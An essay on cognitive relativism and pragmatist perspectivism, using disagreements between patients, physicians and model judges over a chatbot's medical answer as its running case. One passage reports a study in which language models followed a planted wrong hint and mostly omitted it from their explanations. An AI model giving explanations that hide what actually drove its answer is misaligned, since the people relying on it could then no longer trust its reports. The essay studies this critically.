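# Pragmatist Perspectivism and Cognitive Relativism: Ranking Fallible Judges by Experience

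## What it means to judge from a standpoint

Cognitive relativism is the view that the truth of any statement is relative to some standpoint, and that no standpoint is inherently privileged over the others. Pragmatist perspectivism agrees that people always judge from somewhere and for some purpose, but holds that they can compare standpoints by how well the judgements made from them work out in later experience. It draws mainly on the American philosophers William James (1842–1910) and John Dewey (1859–1952). The dispute now matters in practice because hospitals, companies and researchers ask both people and language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to grade what other language models write, and the graders often disagree.

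### One answer, three verdicts

Suppose someone tells a health chatbot, the day after a long flight, that one calf is sore and a little swollen. The chatbot replies that a strained muscle is the likely cause, explains how to rest and stretch the leg, and suggests seeing a doctor if the pain lasts more than a week. The user gives the answer full marks because it was calming and easy to follow. A physician marks it unsafe because swelling in one calf after a flight can mean a blood clot in a deep vein, which needs attention the same day. A second language model, which the chatbot's makers use to screen answers, passes it because it names a plausible cause and tells the user when to see a doctor.

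All three are evaluators, a term for any person, model or test that judges an AI output. A language model in this role is a model judge. The case is invented, but researchers have observed each part of it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an evaluation of paediatric decision support in which model judges, asked for a simple pass or fail, passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Patients and professionals also disagree. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* summarises a study in which Kim and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to questions about sleep with answers from sleep specialists. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers more helpful, while professionals found the specialists' answers more helpful.

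Different verdicts need not contradict each other. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three chatbots' answers to 30 medical questions from an internet forum. The physicians scored qualities including accuracy, appropriateness of urgency and potential harm. The laypeople scored how easy each answer was to understand and to act on, and how much they trusted it. A layperson who gives an answer five out of five for clarity and a physician who gives it one out of five for appropriateness of urgency can both be right.

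Kim's case is harder because both groups used the word "helpful", though one can still ask to whom and for what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* describes a family of views on which many ordinary words depend on a parameter of this kind, so that "helpful" is short for "helpful relative to" something the speaker leaves unsaid. Stating the parameter dissolves some disagreements. It does less to settle the one about the sore leg, where the physician says that a person with these symptoms should not rely on the answer and the model judge's verdict implies that they may.

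### Four questions inside one disagreement

Someone who has to act on the three verdicts faces several questions at once, about truth, justification, trust and purpose.

The verdict "this answer is unsafe", as the physician meant it, can be true even if a scan finds only a strained muscle and no clot in the leg, because the same answer would have led other people who did have clots to stay home. The verdict concerns a whole class of cases, and it includes a view about how much risk is too much.

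Justification is a separate matter, since an evaluator can be right for poor reasons. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* also reports a study in which model judges and clinicians sometimes agreed that an answer to a patient was incomplete, yet rarely named the same omission. A model's stated reasons may also not be what produced its verdict. Afolabi and colleagues gave chatbots 100 multiple-choice medical questions and added a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose that option in 74–85% of runs. Two of the three almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and the third mentioned it about half the time. Those models were answering questions, not grading answers, but model judges are the same kind of system, so it would be rash to assume that their written rationales show how they reached their verdicts.

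Most people who need a verdict cannot inspect the reasons behind it, so they have to decide whom to trust. They trust a judge across many verdicts, and it can be reasonable to trust someone who happens to be wrong today. The better judge also varies with the subject. A patient can tell better than a physician whether the answer was easy to understand, but the physician is better placed to judge whether a swollen calf can wait a week.

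That leaves the question of whose purposes the answer should serve. A chatbot that sent everyone with a sore leg to an emergency department would miss very few clots, but it would frighten and inconvenience many people with strained muscles. Patients, physicians and the chatbot's makers may differ on how to weigh missed clots against needless alarm and inconvenience, and they can't settle which weighting to adopt by measuring accuracy.

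People arguing about evaluators often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. For example, the fact that the three evaluators have different purposes does not show, without further argument, that there is no common truth for them to be right or wrong about.

### Standpoints and fallible judges

A standpoint is a set of purposes, background beliefs and rules of evidence from which someone judges. The physician wants to avoid missing a dangerous condition, has beliefs about how flights affect veins, and treats one-sided swelling as a warning sign. If any of these changed, the physician might judge the same answer differently.

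A standpoint is not the same as a person or a profession. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared two clinicians with four model judges on whether AI responses were appropriate. On the 31 responses that all four models called appropriate, one clinician agreed in 74% of cases and the other in 84%, so "the physician's view" is a simplification. A model judge's standpoint depends partly on its instructions. In the paediatric evaluation, the model judges agreed with physicians when using a graded safety scale, but problems appeared when the prompt asked for a pass or a fail. The pass/fail question introduced a threshold, which implies a view about acceptable risk.

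Any of these evaluators can be wrong. Fallibilism is the view that any judgement may turn out to be wrong, but that possibility alone does not make the judgement doubtful now. René Descartes proposed to set aside every belief he could not be certain of. Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the founder of pragmatism, replied that nobody can do this, and that philosophers should not "pretend to doubt" what they do not doubt in their hearts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatism* (2008) treats established beliefs as innocent until proven guilty, so the lack of a conclusive reason for a belief is not a reason to doubt it. The physician could be mistaken about the leg, but the fact that physicians are sometimes wrong is not a reason to go to bed and ignore the warning. A clear scan would be a reason, and so would evidence that this physician raises the alarm over every sore calf.

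Fallibilism is also not a form of relativism. It concerns how firmly to hold a judgement, while relativism is a claim about what it means for a judgement to be correct. A fallibilist can believe that there is exactly one correct answer about the leg, and that everyone might miss it.

### The two claims of cognitive relativism

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of relativism, and few of them accept the name. Even Richard Rorty (1931–2007), whom many regard as one of its most articulate defenders, preferred to call himself a pragmatist. Emrys Westacott, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Relativism*, nevertheless builds a workable definition from two claims:

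1. Any statement is true or false only relative to a standpoint.
2. None of these standpoints has a metaphysical privilege that sets it above the rest.

The first claim in Westacott's definition applies to "any" statement. Many people would accept that "this answer is helpful" is true for one reader and false for another, but the definition also covers "there is a clot in the left leg."

It also goes further than another idea that sometimes shares the name. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that some truths need concepts that only people who live a certain way have. The Stanford entry on relativism calls such truths "real but visible only from a certain angle". They are not false for people who lack the concepts to see them.

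Westacott points out that committed realists could accept the first claim, though it looks like the more radical one. Realists hold that a statement is true when it fits a reality that exists independently of what anyone thinks. They can say, without giving up their realism, that truth is relative to the standpoint of God or the cosmos, and that other standpoints are right so far as they match it. The second claim provokes most of the opposition because it denies that any standpoint has this status. If it is correct, a physician may give many good reasons for accepting her verdict, but she cannot say that her standpoint is by its nature the one from which things appear as they are.

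Most relativists accept that there can be cogent reasons for preferring one standpoint to another, such as greater consistency or better predictions. They deny that such reasons give the standpoint a special metaphysical status, as the one that God favours or Reason dictates. Their main argument is that any proof of a standpoint's superiority must rest on premises that already belong to that standpoint. Critics often take relativism to mean that any point of view is as good as any other, but Rorty dismissed that idea as "silly", and according to Westacott virtually no well-known philosopher believes it.

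### Privilege and record

Relativists thus reject metaphysical privilege, the authority a standpoint would have by its nature, whatever its record, as the one that shows things as they are. They can still accept earned authority, the revocable trust that people give a judge on a kind of question because of the judge's record on such questions.

Suppose a farmer listens to the local forecast every morning and keeps a record through the winter. The forecaster predicted snow on 50 days and was right on 43. A neighbour who goes by an aching knee also predicted snow on 50 days and was right on 24. The farmer now has good reason to plan by the forecast, at least for next-day snow in that valley. The record gives no reason to consult the forecaster about the price of wheat, or about whether the council should spend money on clearing the roads. If the forecaster does badly next winter, the farmer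 can stop listening.

The forecaster does not need a special position from which the weather shows itself as it really is. If the forecaster did have this metaphysical privilege, the notebook would be unnecessary, and a clear sky on a day of forecast snow would not show that the forecast was wrong. Westacott uses a similar example, in which someone predicts snow and watches to see whether it falls. He notes that relativists have no objection to this as an account of everyday checking. They object when a philosopher treats the successful check as proof of contact with reality as it is apart from all experience.

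The forecaster example suggests that a judge can earn authority without metaphysical privilege, but it is a favourable case. It is clear within a day whether snow has arrived, the farmer and the neighbour agree on what snow looks like, and both want to know the same thing. In the case of the sore leg, the people who run the chatbot may never learn what happened to the user, and they may not agree with the physician about what counts as a good result.

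A relativist can further object that counting hits in a notebook is itself a rule of evidence, and that it belongs to the farmer's standpoint. A neighbour who thinks the knee registers something deeper than snowfall will not be persuaded by the tally. Perhaps this shows that the forecaster has authority only for people who already care about prediction. Or perhaps it shows only that somebody always has to read the record, which would be true of any evidence.

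### Pragmatism and the trouble with "perspective"

Pragmatism, which began in the United States around 1870, starts from the link between thinking and acting. Peirce, James and Dewey treated beliefs as habits of action, so that believing the ice will hold is partly being ready to walk on it. They clarified an idea by asking what difference it would make to experience if it were true. In Peirce's example, to call a thing hard is to expect that many other substances will not scratch it. They tested ideas by acting on them and seeing what followed. In *Pragmatism, Perspectivism, and the Historicity of Science*, the philosopher of science Hasok Chang reads the tradition as an empiricism that takes experience as the only ultimate source of learning and accepts no higher authority. This leaves no place for metaphysical privilege, which helps to explain why Westacott names James and Dewey among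 the philosophers in whose work a relativistic view of truth can be found or inferred. It also makes the farmer's notebook more important than it would be to someone who hoped for a better kind of proof.

"Pragmatist perspectivism" is a later label for James's and Dewey's position. Pragmatists hold that people find out about things largely by doing something with them. As James wrote, "The knower is an actor". The word "perspective" can therefore mislead, because it suggests a spectator who stands in one spot and passively takes in a partial view of an object that is already complete, which is a picture of knowledge that pragmatists reject.

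Chang calls the metaphor seductive and "deeply misleading" for a related reason, and he distinguishes a modest use of it from a stronger one. In the modest use, different perspectives reveal different sides of one object, and an investigator with enough of them can assemble the whole, as a CT scanner builds a three-dimensional image of an organ from flat X-ray sections. Applied to the chatbot's answer, this would mean that the patient, physician and model judge each see one side of its quality, and that combining their scores would show the whole. In the stronger use, which Chang prefers, nobody can describe the object except in the concepts of some perspective, so there is no finished original to check the assembled picture against. The patient is deciding whether to go to bed, the physician whether to call someone in, and the chatbot's makers whether to release the answer. Their verdicts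 may or may not add up to one measure of quality. Chang thinks whether perspectives can be linked, or one reduced to another, is an empirical question in each case.

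## The case for cognitive relativism

The main argument for relativism starts from a point close to Chang's view that people can describe an object only in the concepts of some perspective. The relativist's version concerns how people test whether a belief is true.

### From checking beliefs to relative truth

Westacott's account of the argument in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes down to four steps:

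1. To test a belief is to see whether it fits with other beliefs.
2. Nobody can compare the whole body of beliefs with reality as it is apart from experience.
3. A concept has a proper use only where experience could show whether it applies.
4. So "true" has no use beyond what the rules of some standpoint establish.

Someone can confirm that the sea is salty by tasting the water, but only with the help of other beliefs: that the sample is typical, that nothing else tastes quite like salt, and that the taster's tongue is working today. Better instruments do not remove this dependence. When an operator presses an ultrasound probe on a sore leg and the vein fails to flatten, the scan indicates a clot to someone who believes that healthy veins flatten under pressure and that the operator found the right vein. People can check those beliefs too, but each check relies on others.

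To get outside this process, a person would need what Westacott calls a "sideways on" view of both the believer and the world as it is before anyone experiences it. Nobody can have that view, because anyone who looks is already a believer having an experience. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who argued in the eighteenth century that people can know only a world that the human mind has shaped.

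The conclusion depends most on the third step, an old principle of empiricism. Because of this principle, relativists accept the everyday check on a snow forecast but not the philosopher's talk of a match between human belief as a whole and a world that nobody has experienced. Nothing would count as finding such a match or failing to find it.

A realist can accept the first two steps, which describe how people find things out, and reject the third, which turns them into a claim about what truth is. Suppose a sailor with a swollen leg died in 1700 and was lost at sea. Nobody will ever learn whether he had a clot, but the realist says that he either had one or did not, and that this depended on his leg, not on how anyone examines legs. Relativists can agree that he either had a clot or did not, because they share the standpoint of modern medicine, which treats veins that way. But they see no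 use in the realist's further claim that this would be true apart from every standpoint.

The first step is also open to question. A traveller who expects fresh water and tastes salt has done more than compare one belief with another, because something other than her beliefs produced the taste. A relativist can accept this, because the surprise does not settle whether the traveller should change her mind about the lake or distrust her tongue, and she will use other beliefs to decide.

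Someone who accepts all four steps becomes a cognitive relativist only by adding that there are several standpoints and that none of them is privileged. Kant thought that the forms the mind gives to experience are common to all human beings, so there is a single human standpoint and well-founded judgements made from it are objectively true.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam, one of relativism's best-known critics, gave an example that supports the first addition. Three things, A, B and C, lie on a table. By common sense, there are three objects. A logician who treats every combination of objects as a further object counts seven: A, B, C, A+B, A+C, B+C and A+B+C. Neither count can be called right until somebody decides how to use the word "object". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this example is harder for relativists to use than it looks. If the two counters mean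 different things by "object", they do not disagree, and nobody needs relative truth to explain their different counts. If they mean the same thing, it seems that they cannot both be right. Relativists answer that each count is right relative to its own scheme, but that answer relies on the notion of relative truth that the example was supposed to support.

To support the second addition, relativists argue that any proof that one standpoint is superior is circular. Critics point out that a privileged standpoint might exist even if nobody can prove it does. According to Westacott, relativists are likely to reply that insisting on a superiority nobody can demonstrate is dogmatic and pointless, and also implausible when people claim it for their own standpoint.

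### What relativists allow and what they withhold

None of this commits a relativist to treating all views alike, a position Rorty called "silly". Rorty preferred the sun-centred description of the solar system to the one it replaced. He also preferred descriptions of human beings as entitled to equal rights before the law to descriptions that allowed slavery. In both cases his reason was that the newer description serves people's purposes better, and he would not add that it is closer to an independent truth.

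Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), is harder to classify. He argued that routine science takes place within a paradigm, an overarching theory such as Dalton's atomic theory, whose concepts scientists use to describe what they see. He thought the change from Ptolemy's system to Copernicus's was so deep that he was tempted to say astronomers afterwards "lived in a different world". He later distanced himself from the more radical readings of such remarks. He also wrote that in choosing a paradigm there is "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community".

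That last remark is compatible with scientists having cogent reasons for their choice, rather than simply taking a vote. Westacott counts Kuhn among the relativists who allow such reasons for preferring one standpoint. A community of astronomers can assent to a theory because it predicts the positions of the planets better than another. Kuhn's point is that there is no higher authority to confirm that the astronomers weighed the reasons correctly.

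Relativists do not infer metaphysical privilege from such reasons. A relativist and a realist can both believe that the earth goes round the sun, call that belief true, and call its discovery progress. The relativist means progress by the values and concerns of modern science, which both share. Likewise, a relativist with a sore leg can trust the scan over the model judge and go straight to hospital.

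A critic may object that, on this view, better predictions are not evidence that the preferred standpoint leads to objectively true beliefs. Most relativists would concede this, because they have no use for that notion of objective truth. They give up the kind of guarantee realists hope for, which they think no one has ever had.

### Plato's charge of self-refutation

Many critics doubt that anyone can hold cognitive relativism consistently. Rorty, in *Universalist Grandeur, Romantic Depth, Pragmatist Cunning*, traces the hostility to Plato, who tried to make "relativist philosophy" a contradiction in terms. Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus* argues against Protagoras, a fifth-century BC teacher who claimed that man is the measure of all things. On this view, if a wind feels cold to one person and not to another, it is cold for the first and not for the second, and neither is mistaken.

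Plato used Protagoras's doctrine against him. Protagoras holds that what people believe is true, but most people believe that he is wrong, so he must accept that his own doctrine is false.

The argument omits Protagoras's qualification that a judgement is true *for the person who makes it*. With the qualification restored, it follows only that his doctrine is false for his opponents, which he can admit while the doctrine remains true for him. Some scholars think Plato dropped the qualification by accident. Erginel (2009), in *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus*, finds this unlikely, because Plato carefully includes it when he states the doctrine just before attacking it. Erginel thinks Plato had a better argument in mind, that relativism either refutes itself or violates the conditions of rational discourse in some other way.

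Modern relativists usually relate truth to a culture or a conceptual scheme, not to a single person, but they can answer the charge of self-refutation in the same way. They could say that all truths are relative except this one. Westacott thinks that this may be coherent but is implausible, since it is hard to see what would justify the exception. He prefers to concede that relativism is false from the standpoint of metaphysical realism. Relativists can admit this and still affirm relativism, because they are not metaphysical realists. Biologists can likewise admit that the theory of evolution is false from the standpoint of Christian fundamentalism and still affirm it, for good reasons.

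The philosopher Steven Hales has tried to show formally that a position of this kind is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his logic has one operator for "true in some perspectives" and another for "true in all perspectives". Hales concedes that "everything is relative" is inconsistent but argues that "everything that is true is relatively true" is consistent. Not everyone accepts this result, but the simple form of Plato's argument does not defeat a relativist who consistently qualifies claims as true relative to a perspective.

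A more serious difficulty is that it is unclear what qualifications like "for me" mean. "It is true for me that my leg is fine" sounds like a roundabout way of saying "I believe that my leg is fine". If it means no more than that, relativism is only the observation that people believe different things. Harvey Siegel, a critic of relativism, argues that relativists need a notion stronger than belief but weaker than plain truth, and he doubts that they can construct one.

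One proposal is that a statement is true relative to someone's framework if she would believe it after reasoning cogently, by her own standards, from all the relevant information. This leaves room for error, because someone who decides that her leg is fine is wrong by her own standards if a scan would have convinced her otherwise. But the proposal relies on relevant information, and a consistent relativist has to say that what counts as true information is also relative.

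### What arguing commits a person to

Erginel's dilemma leaves open the possibility that relativism is consistent but nobody can argue for it without giving it up. Putnam held that ordinary rational discourse presupposes a non-relative notion of truth. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas similarly argued that people cannot communicate successfully unless they are committed to truth as well as sincerity. When people argue, they normally want their opponents to recognize their own mistakes. If Protagoras thinks that his opponents' view is true for them, it is not obvious why he should argue with them.

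Westacott (2000), in *Relativism, Truth and Implicit Commitments*, replies that an action commits a person to a belief only if the person would have no reason to perform the action without that belief. Carrying an umbrella, for example, does not commit anyone to believing that it will rain, because a person who only thinks it might rain also has a reason to carry one. On this test, critics must show that relativists would have no reason to argue unless they believed in non-relative truth.

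That is difficult to show. Suppose the physician is a relativist and tells the chatbot's makers that its answer about the leg is unsafe. Like her, they want to prevent deaths and accept scans as evidence, so she can hope to persuade them by these shared standards. If she succeeds, they may change the chatbot. This gives her a good reason to argue, whatever her theory of truth.

Habermas may still be right that speakers commit themselves to the truth of what they say. Relativists can accept this, since it does not follow that speakers commit themselves to a *non-relative* truth. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Westacott adds that even if everyday talk did presuppose such a truth, philosophers would not have to build it into their theories. Everyday notions of space and time may also be non-relative, but physicists do not have to conform to them.

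The reply is weaker when the two sides share few standards. Gareth Evans, a British philosopher of language, argued that people can't make or interpret assertions unless they share a distinction between correct and incorrect ones, because otherwise they wouldn't know what speakers are aiming at. Relativists can say that speakers aim at truth according to the scheme they share with their listeners, but then communication between people with different schemes seems impossible.

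The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that schemes could differ so much. He argued that to interpret other people, we have to assume that most of what they say is true by our own standards. If a group shared almost none of our beliefs, we could not recognise the sounds they made as a language. Davidson meant this as an objection to relativism, and it does count against the idea that people can have standpoints too different for them to understand each other. But it also helps relativists explain why they argue, because if Davidson is right, anyone they can argue with already agrees with them about a great deal.

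### Whether relativists can criticise norms

Putnam also objected that relativists try to discuss reason in purely descriptive terms, like social scientists who report what each culture accepts as a good reason without approving or disapproving. He called this "mental suicide". People also use reason to criticize the norms of their own culture, and a description of those norms leaves this use out.

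Some relativists invite the charge. Rorty wrote that whether a statement is warranted is a "sociological matter", settled by observing how the speaker's peers receive it. Taken literally, this means that a physician's warning about a drug is unwarranted, however good her evidence, as long as all her colleagues reject it. The French philosopher Michel Foucault suggested that people came to classify homosexuality as a disease because their framework linked the natural with the healthy, and that this framework became established because it served certain interests. If nothing more can be said, opponents of the classification can only hope that other interests will win.

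Westacott replies that some relativists are drawn to such views but that relativism does not entail them. A standpoint includes purposes and values as well as customs, and people can use those purposes and values to criticise the customs. For example, someone who accepts that medicine exists to relieve suffering can object that the classification caused suffering and cured nobody, without claiming to speak for Reason itself. Critics can also borrow from outside their own culture, as the French writer Denis Diderot did in the eighteenth century when he used an idealised picture of life in Tahiti to attack European customs and Europe's mission to civilise other peoples.

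This kind of criticism has a limit. A relativist can oppose people who reject all of her values, but she cannot say they are mistaken by a standard that holds regardless of what anyone values. Putnam wanted reason to provide such a standard. A realist can at least claim that these people are mistaken by such a standard, though those who reject the realist's premises will find this no more persuasive than the relativist's criticism.

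### Relative truth and relative justification

The argument so far has been about truth, but someone can be a relativist about justification, or what counts as a good reason for a belief, without being a relativist about truth. Suppose a ship's doctor, days from port and with no scanner on board, sees a sailor with one swollen calf. She may be justified in believing that he has a clot from the swelling and his history alone. A hospital doctor with a scanner down the corridor would be careless to rely on only those. The evidence needed to justify the belief differs between ship and hospital, but whether the patient has a clot does not depend on where the doctor works.

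In *Epistemic relativism*, Stich calls an account of good reasoning relativistic if its assessments depend on facts about the person or group doing the reasoning. On such an account, it generally makes no sense to ask whether one system of reasoning is better than another without saying for whom. Stich argues that two of the most popular accounts of good reasoning are, or may well turn out to be, relativistic, though their defenders often don't notice.

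The first account comes from Nelson Goodman, and John Rawls later named its end point "reflective equilibrium". People start with general rules of inference and with particular inferences they accept. They amend a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. When rules and inferences agree, both are justified, and Goodman thought they needed no other justification. But two people who start from different judgements may end up with different rules, and each set would then be justified for the person who holds it.

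The second account is reliabilism, which ranks a system of reasoning by how well it produces true beliefs and avoids false ones. That ranking depends on the reasoner's surroundings. Stich imagines a demon that feeds two people systematically misleading evidence. One reasons as most people do, and the other in a way that had always seemed mad. The normal reasoner now collects more and more false beliefs, while the mad one may do much better. Stich thinks a method's success is also likely to depend on more ordinary conditions, such as whether a society has writing or how it organises its scholars. A successful method can even change its surroundings so that it stops working. A shopkeeper who spots forged banknotes by their smudged ink will do well until the forgers notice and print more cleanly.

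Neither account implies that all ways of reasoning are equally good. Stich points out that a reliabilist makes severe demands on reasoners and, for a given person in a given setting, will usually rank one system above another. He also answers the worry that relativism about justification disconnects reasoning from truth. Two people might each use the best system for their circumstances, have much the same evidence and still reach incompatible beliefs, in which case at least one of them would be mistaken. Good reasoning does not guarantee truth, but on the reliabilist account it gives people the best chance of truth that their circumstances allow, and Stich thinks it unreasonable to expect more.

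When Stich says that one of the two must be mistaken, he measures both against the same truth. In reliabilism as he presents it, the ranking of methods depends on circumstances, but the truth of the beliefs they produce does not. Reflective equilibrium has no such common measure, so if two people reach different sets of rules by Goodman's process, the process itself gives no way to rank one set above the other.

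Other philosophers discuss a stronger relativism about justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* describes a version that the philosopher Paul Boghossian formulated to attack it. This version combines three claims. First, there are no absolute facts about which beliefs a piece of evidence justifies. Second, people who say that evidence justifies a belief can be right only if they mean that it does so according to the system of rules they accept. Third, there are many such systems, and no facts make one more correct than another. Boghossian argues that nobody can state this view coherently, because anyone who compares the systems already treats some principles, such as those of deduction, as valid for everyone.

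Crispin Wright, a British philosopher, objects that the second claim misrepresents relativists. Judging by a set of standards differs from judging that those standards require a certain verdict. A physician who says "this swelling is a reason to order a scan" is using the rules of medicine. An anthropologist who says "according to the rules of medicine, this swelling is a reason to order a scan" is reporting them, and could do so while thinking medicine is nonsense. Wright thinks a relativist can mean what the physician means and hold that it is true, but only relatively.

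Even if the stronger view is coherent, we need a reason to accept it. Howard Sankey, who is not a relativist, has used ancient scepticism to build what he considers the best argument for it. To justify a rule of evidence, one can cite another rule, which then needs its own justification, or the rule itself, which is circular. So no rule has an ultimate justification, and in this respect all rules are equal. Beliefs can then be justified only by whatever rules are in force locally.

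Markus Seidel doubts the last step. If every rule equally lacks justification, it is hard to see how a rule could justify anything merely because people in some place follow it, and the argument seems to lead to scepticism instead. A reliabilist of Stich's kind can answer that a rule of evidence's justification depends on how often it leads people to true beliefs in the setting where they use it, though someone then has to find out which of those beliefs are true.

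## James on truth and the test of experience

William James argued in *Pragmatism* (1907), a book of public lectures, that people find out whether a belief is true by acting on it and seeing whether it leads them well through later experience. More controversially, he held that a belief's truth consists in its leading people well.

### How ideas become true

James accepts the dictionary definition of truth as the agreement of ideas with reality, but thinks it explains little until somebody says what "agreement" is. The common assumption that a true idea copies its object fits some cases, such as someone who looks at a clock on the wall, shuts his eyes and still has a fair copy of the dial in mind. But unless he makes clocks, he has no such copy of the works, and it is hard to see what an idea of the spring's elasticity could copy. Donaldson adds in *What was James's Theory of Truth?* that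 a person may correctly believe that a falling weight drives the clock without picturing the mechanism.

James found a further reason for doubt in the history of science. Until about 1850, he wrote, almost everyone thought scientific laws were exact copies of a code that existed apart from human beings. Then mathematicians and scientists produced so many rival geometries and hypotheses, each good for some purposes but not others, that it became hard to regard any of them as the copy. In *Le pragmatisme et la pensée perspectiviste*, Gori (2019) treats this as a relativist problem to which James responded constructively, by looking for standards people could still use to judge ideas once they no longer expected those ideas to be copies.

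James explained an idea's agreement with reality by how the idea guides people, rather than by whether it copies reality. In his example, a starving man lost in the woods finds what looks like a cow-path and thinks there must be a house at the end of it. If he follows the path and reaches the house, he has verified his thought, and James writes that truth "happens to an idea" in this way. An idea agrees with reality if it guides people to the thing itself or its surroundings, or helps them deal with the thing better than they otherwise would.

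People test very few of their beliefs this way. James's audience could time his lecture by the clock on the wall without having seen its works, and they believed in Japan without having been there. He compares such beliefs to banknotes, which pass as long as nobody refuses them. People rely on each other to check different things. Because things come in kinds, someone who has opened one clock can also assume a good deal about the rest. But somebody must have checked directly, or the whole system would collapse like credit with no cash behind it.

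James thought that three things limit what people can call true. A new belief has to fit what they sense, over which they have almost no control, and fixed relations between ideas, such as that one and one make two. It also has to fit the stock of earlier truths, although these sometimes give way. James wrote that "the squeeze is so tight that there is little loose play for any hypothesis". People choose between theories by taste only when both fit equally well, and then they prefer the more elegant or economical one.

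James imagined a rationalist protesting that the belief about the clock is already true, even if nobody ever checks it. He replied with a joke from the German writer Lessing, in which a boy asks why the richest people have the most money. The boy treats wealth as the cause of having money, though the two are the same. James thought rationalists make the same mistake when they treat truth as a hidden quality that explains why a belief stands up in practice. For him, calling an unchecked belief true only means that it would stand up if someone checked it.

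The comparison between truth and wealth is not exact, because being rich is just having a lot of money, while a belief about the clock holds up when tested because of wheels and weights that are not part of the belief. James gave such facts outside the belief more prominence when he answered his critics.

### Truth for now and absolute truth

For centuries astronomers used Ptolemy's earth-centred system to predict where the planets would appear. James calls the system relatively true, or true within the limits of its users' experience, but absolutely false. He defines absolute truth as what no further experience will ever alter, and describes it as a vanishing point towards which people imagine all their temporary truths will converge. Meanwhile, he says, they have to live by the truth they can get today and "be ready to-morrow to call it falsehood".

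James denies that the sun went round the earth until Copernicus changed people's minds, though his account of truth could suggest this. When later astronomers judge that the earth was moving all along, their judgement applies to Ptolemy's time too, even though Ptolemy had not reached that conclusion.

Donaldson reads James's "temporary truth" as a belief that someone can reasonably take to be true given the evidence so far. That makes it closer to a justified belief than to a true one, and James might have avoided some trouble by saying so. Donaldson quotes Henry Jackman's remark that a temporary truth is ordinarily no more a kind of truth than a purported spy is a kind of spy. Donaldson takes this as an objection to James's wording, not to his theory.

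Absolute truth in James's sense resembles Peirce's 1878 account of truth as "the opinion which is fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". Despite the word "fated", this is more a claim about what would happen if inquiry went on indefinitely than a prophecy. A belief is true if it would withstand any amount of further investigation by a community that anyone might join. Peirce tied truth to this final opinion, but James thought it too remote to act on. He therefore also called beliefs true when they had served people well so far, in science or for many other purposes.

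Both accounts face a problem when evidence is lost, as with the sailor lost at sea in 1700. Opinion will never converge on whether he had a clot, which may seem to imply that neither answer is true. James replied in a dialogue, where his pragmatist maintains that only one account of such an event could ever be true, because the event itself has already determined which.

That is a sensible answer, but it means the event determines what is true, whereas convergence was supposed to explain what truth is. Donaldson reconciles the two through James's metaphysics, on which the world consists of experiences, including some that nobody has. The ideal opinion would then organise all these experiences, so it would cover the sailor's leg even though no investigator could reach it. Donaldson does not expect many philosophers today to find this attractive.

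### A relativist with an ideal standard

James's critics Heinrich Rickert and Hugo Münsterberg accused pragmatists of repeating the error of Protagoras, which they called *Relativismus*. They argued that relativists cannot consistently regard their own principles as absolutely true, or even form the idea of an opinion that everyone might accept and nobody should ever wish to change. James answered them in "Abstractionism and 'Relativismus'", an essay in *The Meaning of Truth* (1909).

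James accepted that pragmatists are "typical relativists". But he believed his own account of truth as firmly as any rationalist believed a rival one, and he expected that the more people tested it, the more they would agree with it. If they arrived at a better account, he thought, they would be right to call his untrue to the extent that it differed. Anyone who admits that their opinion may need correcting is already using an ideal standard, because there must be something the opinion could fall short of. James claimed that no relativist "who ever actually walked the earth" had rejected such a standard. He thought rationalists had invented the person who declares that no statement is true, including that one, as an easy target.

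James defends a relativist who denies only that anyone has found for certain, at any given moment, what the absolute truth is. James thought his better opponents agreed. Rickert defined truth as what people ought to believe, even if nobody ever does, but his only way of reaching it was the usual one of testing opinions against each other and against facts. Since James would test them the same way, he saw nothing practical left to argue about.

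This is a weaker relativism than the one Westacott defines. Taken alone, it amounts to fallibilism, which realists can share. But James also rejects metaphysical privilege, and he counts the idea that truth may vary with a person's standpoint among his dearest beliefs. That idea fits his temporary truths well. His absolute truth, however, is not relative to any standpoint people now hold. If it is relative to anything, it is relative to the standpoint they would share after every possible test, which would have its authority because it had passed those tests. A thoroughgoing relativist can ask why only one standpoint would pass them all.

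### How James ranks judges

James's opponents also argued that truth could not come from opinions at all. If a billion people held an opinion and one person rejected it, they said, that one person might still be right, so a majority vote cannot determine truth. James agreed that it cannot, but he thought the argument wrongly reduced an opinion to the fact that somebody holds it. He called this mistake "vicious abstractionism". Actual opinions have causes, and people form them by looking at things and by arguing with others who have looked too.

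With those surroundings in view, James thought, some opinions plainly deserve more weight than others. He claimed that people already agree on the following points:

1. Experience is experience of an independent reality, and in the long run it is useless to resist its pressure.
2. The more experience people have, the better placed they are to find the truth, so those with more of it are better authorities.
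3. Some people are also better at interpreting the experience they have had.
4. Wise people compare notes, discuss, and follow the opinion of their betters.
5. The more systematically people compare and weigh opinions, the truer the surviving opinions are likely to be.

James covers all this in little more than a sentence, without defending each step. The first step assumes that false beliefs will sooner or later cause trouble for the people who hold them, though James's "in the long run" may be longer than anyone's life. Trouble is likely if they are wrong about the depth of a river they plan to wade across, but less likely if the river is on another continent.

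For James, the value of experience depends on whether it corrects people. A harbour pilot who has brought 500 ships past a sandbank knows the channel well, because a ship that leaves the channel runs aground. A manager who has interviewed 500 job applicants may know less than we would expect, because she never learns how the people she rejected would have done. Even the pilot's experience becomes unreliable when a storm moves the sand.

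James writes that some people are wiser "by nature". This need not imply metaphysical privilege, because a port can rely on the pilot who runs aground less often, whether or not his skill is inborn. Where nobody records how often interpreters are wrong, people can identify good ones only by asking whose interpretations seem right to them, so they will tend to choose those who already agree with them.

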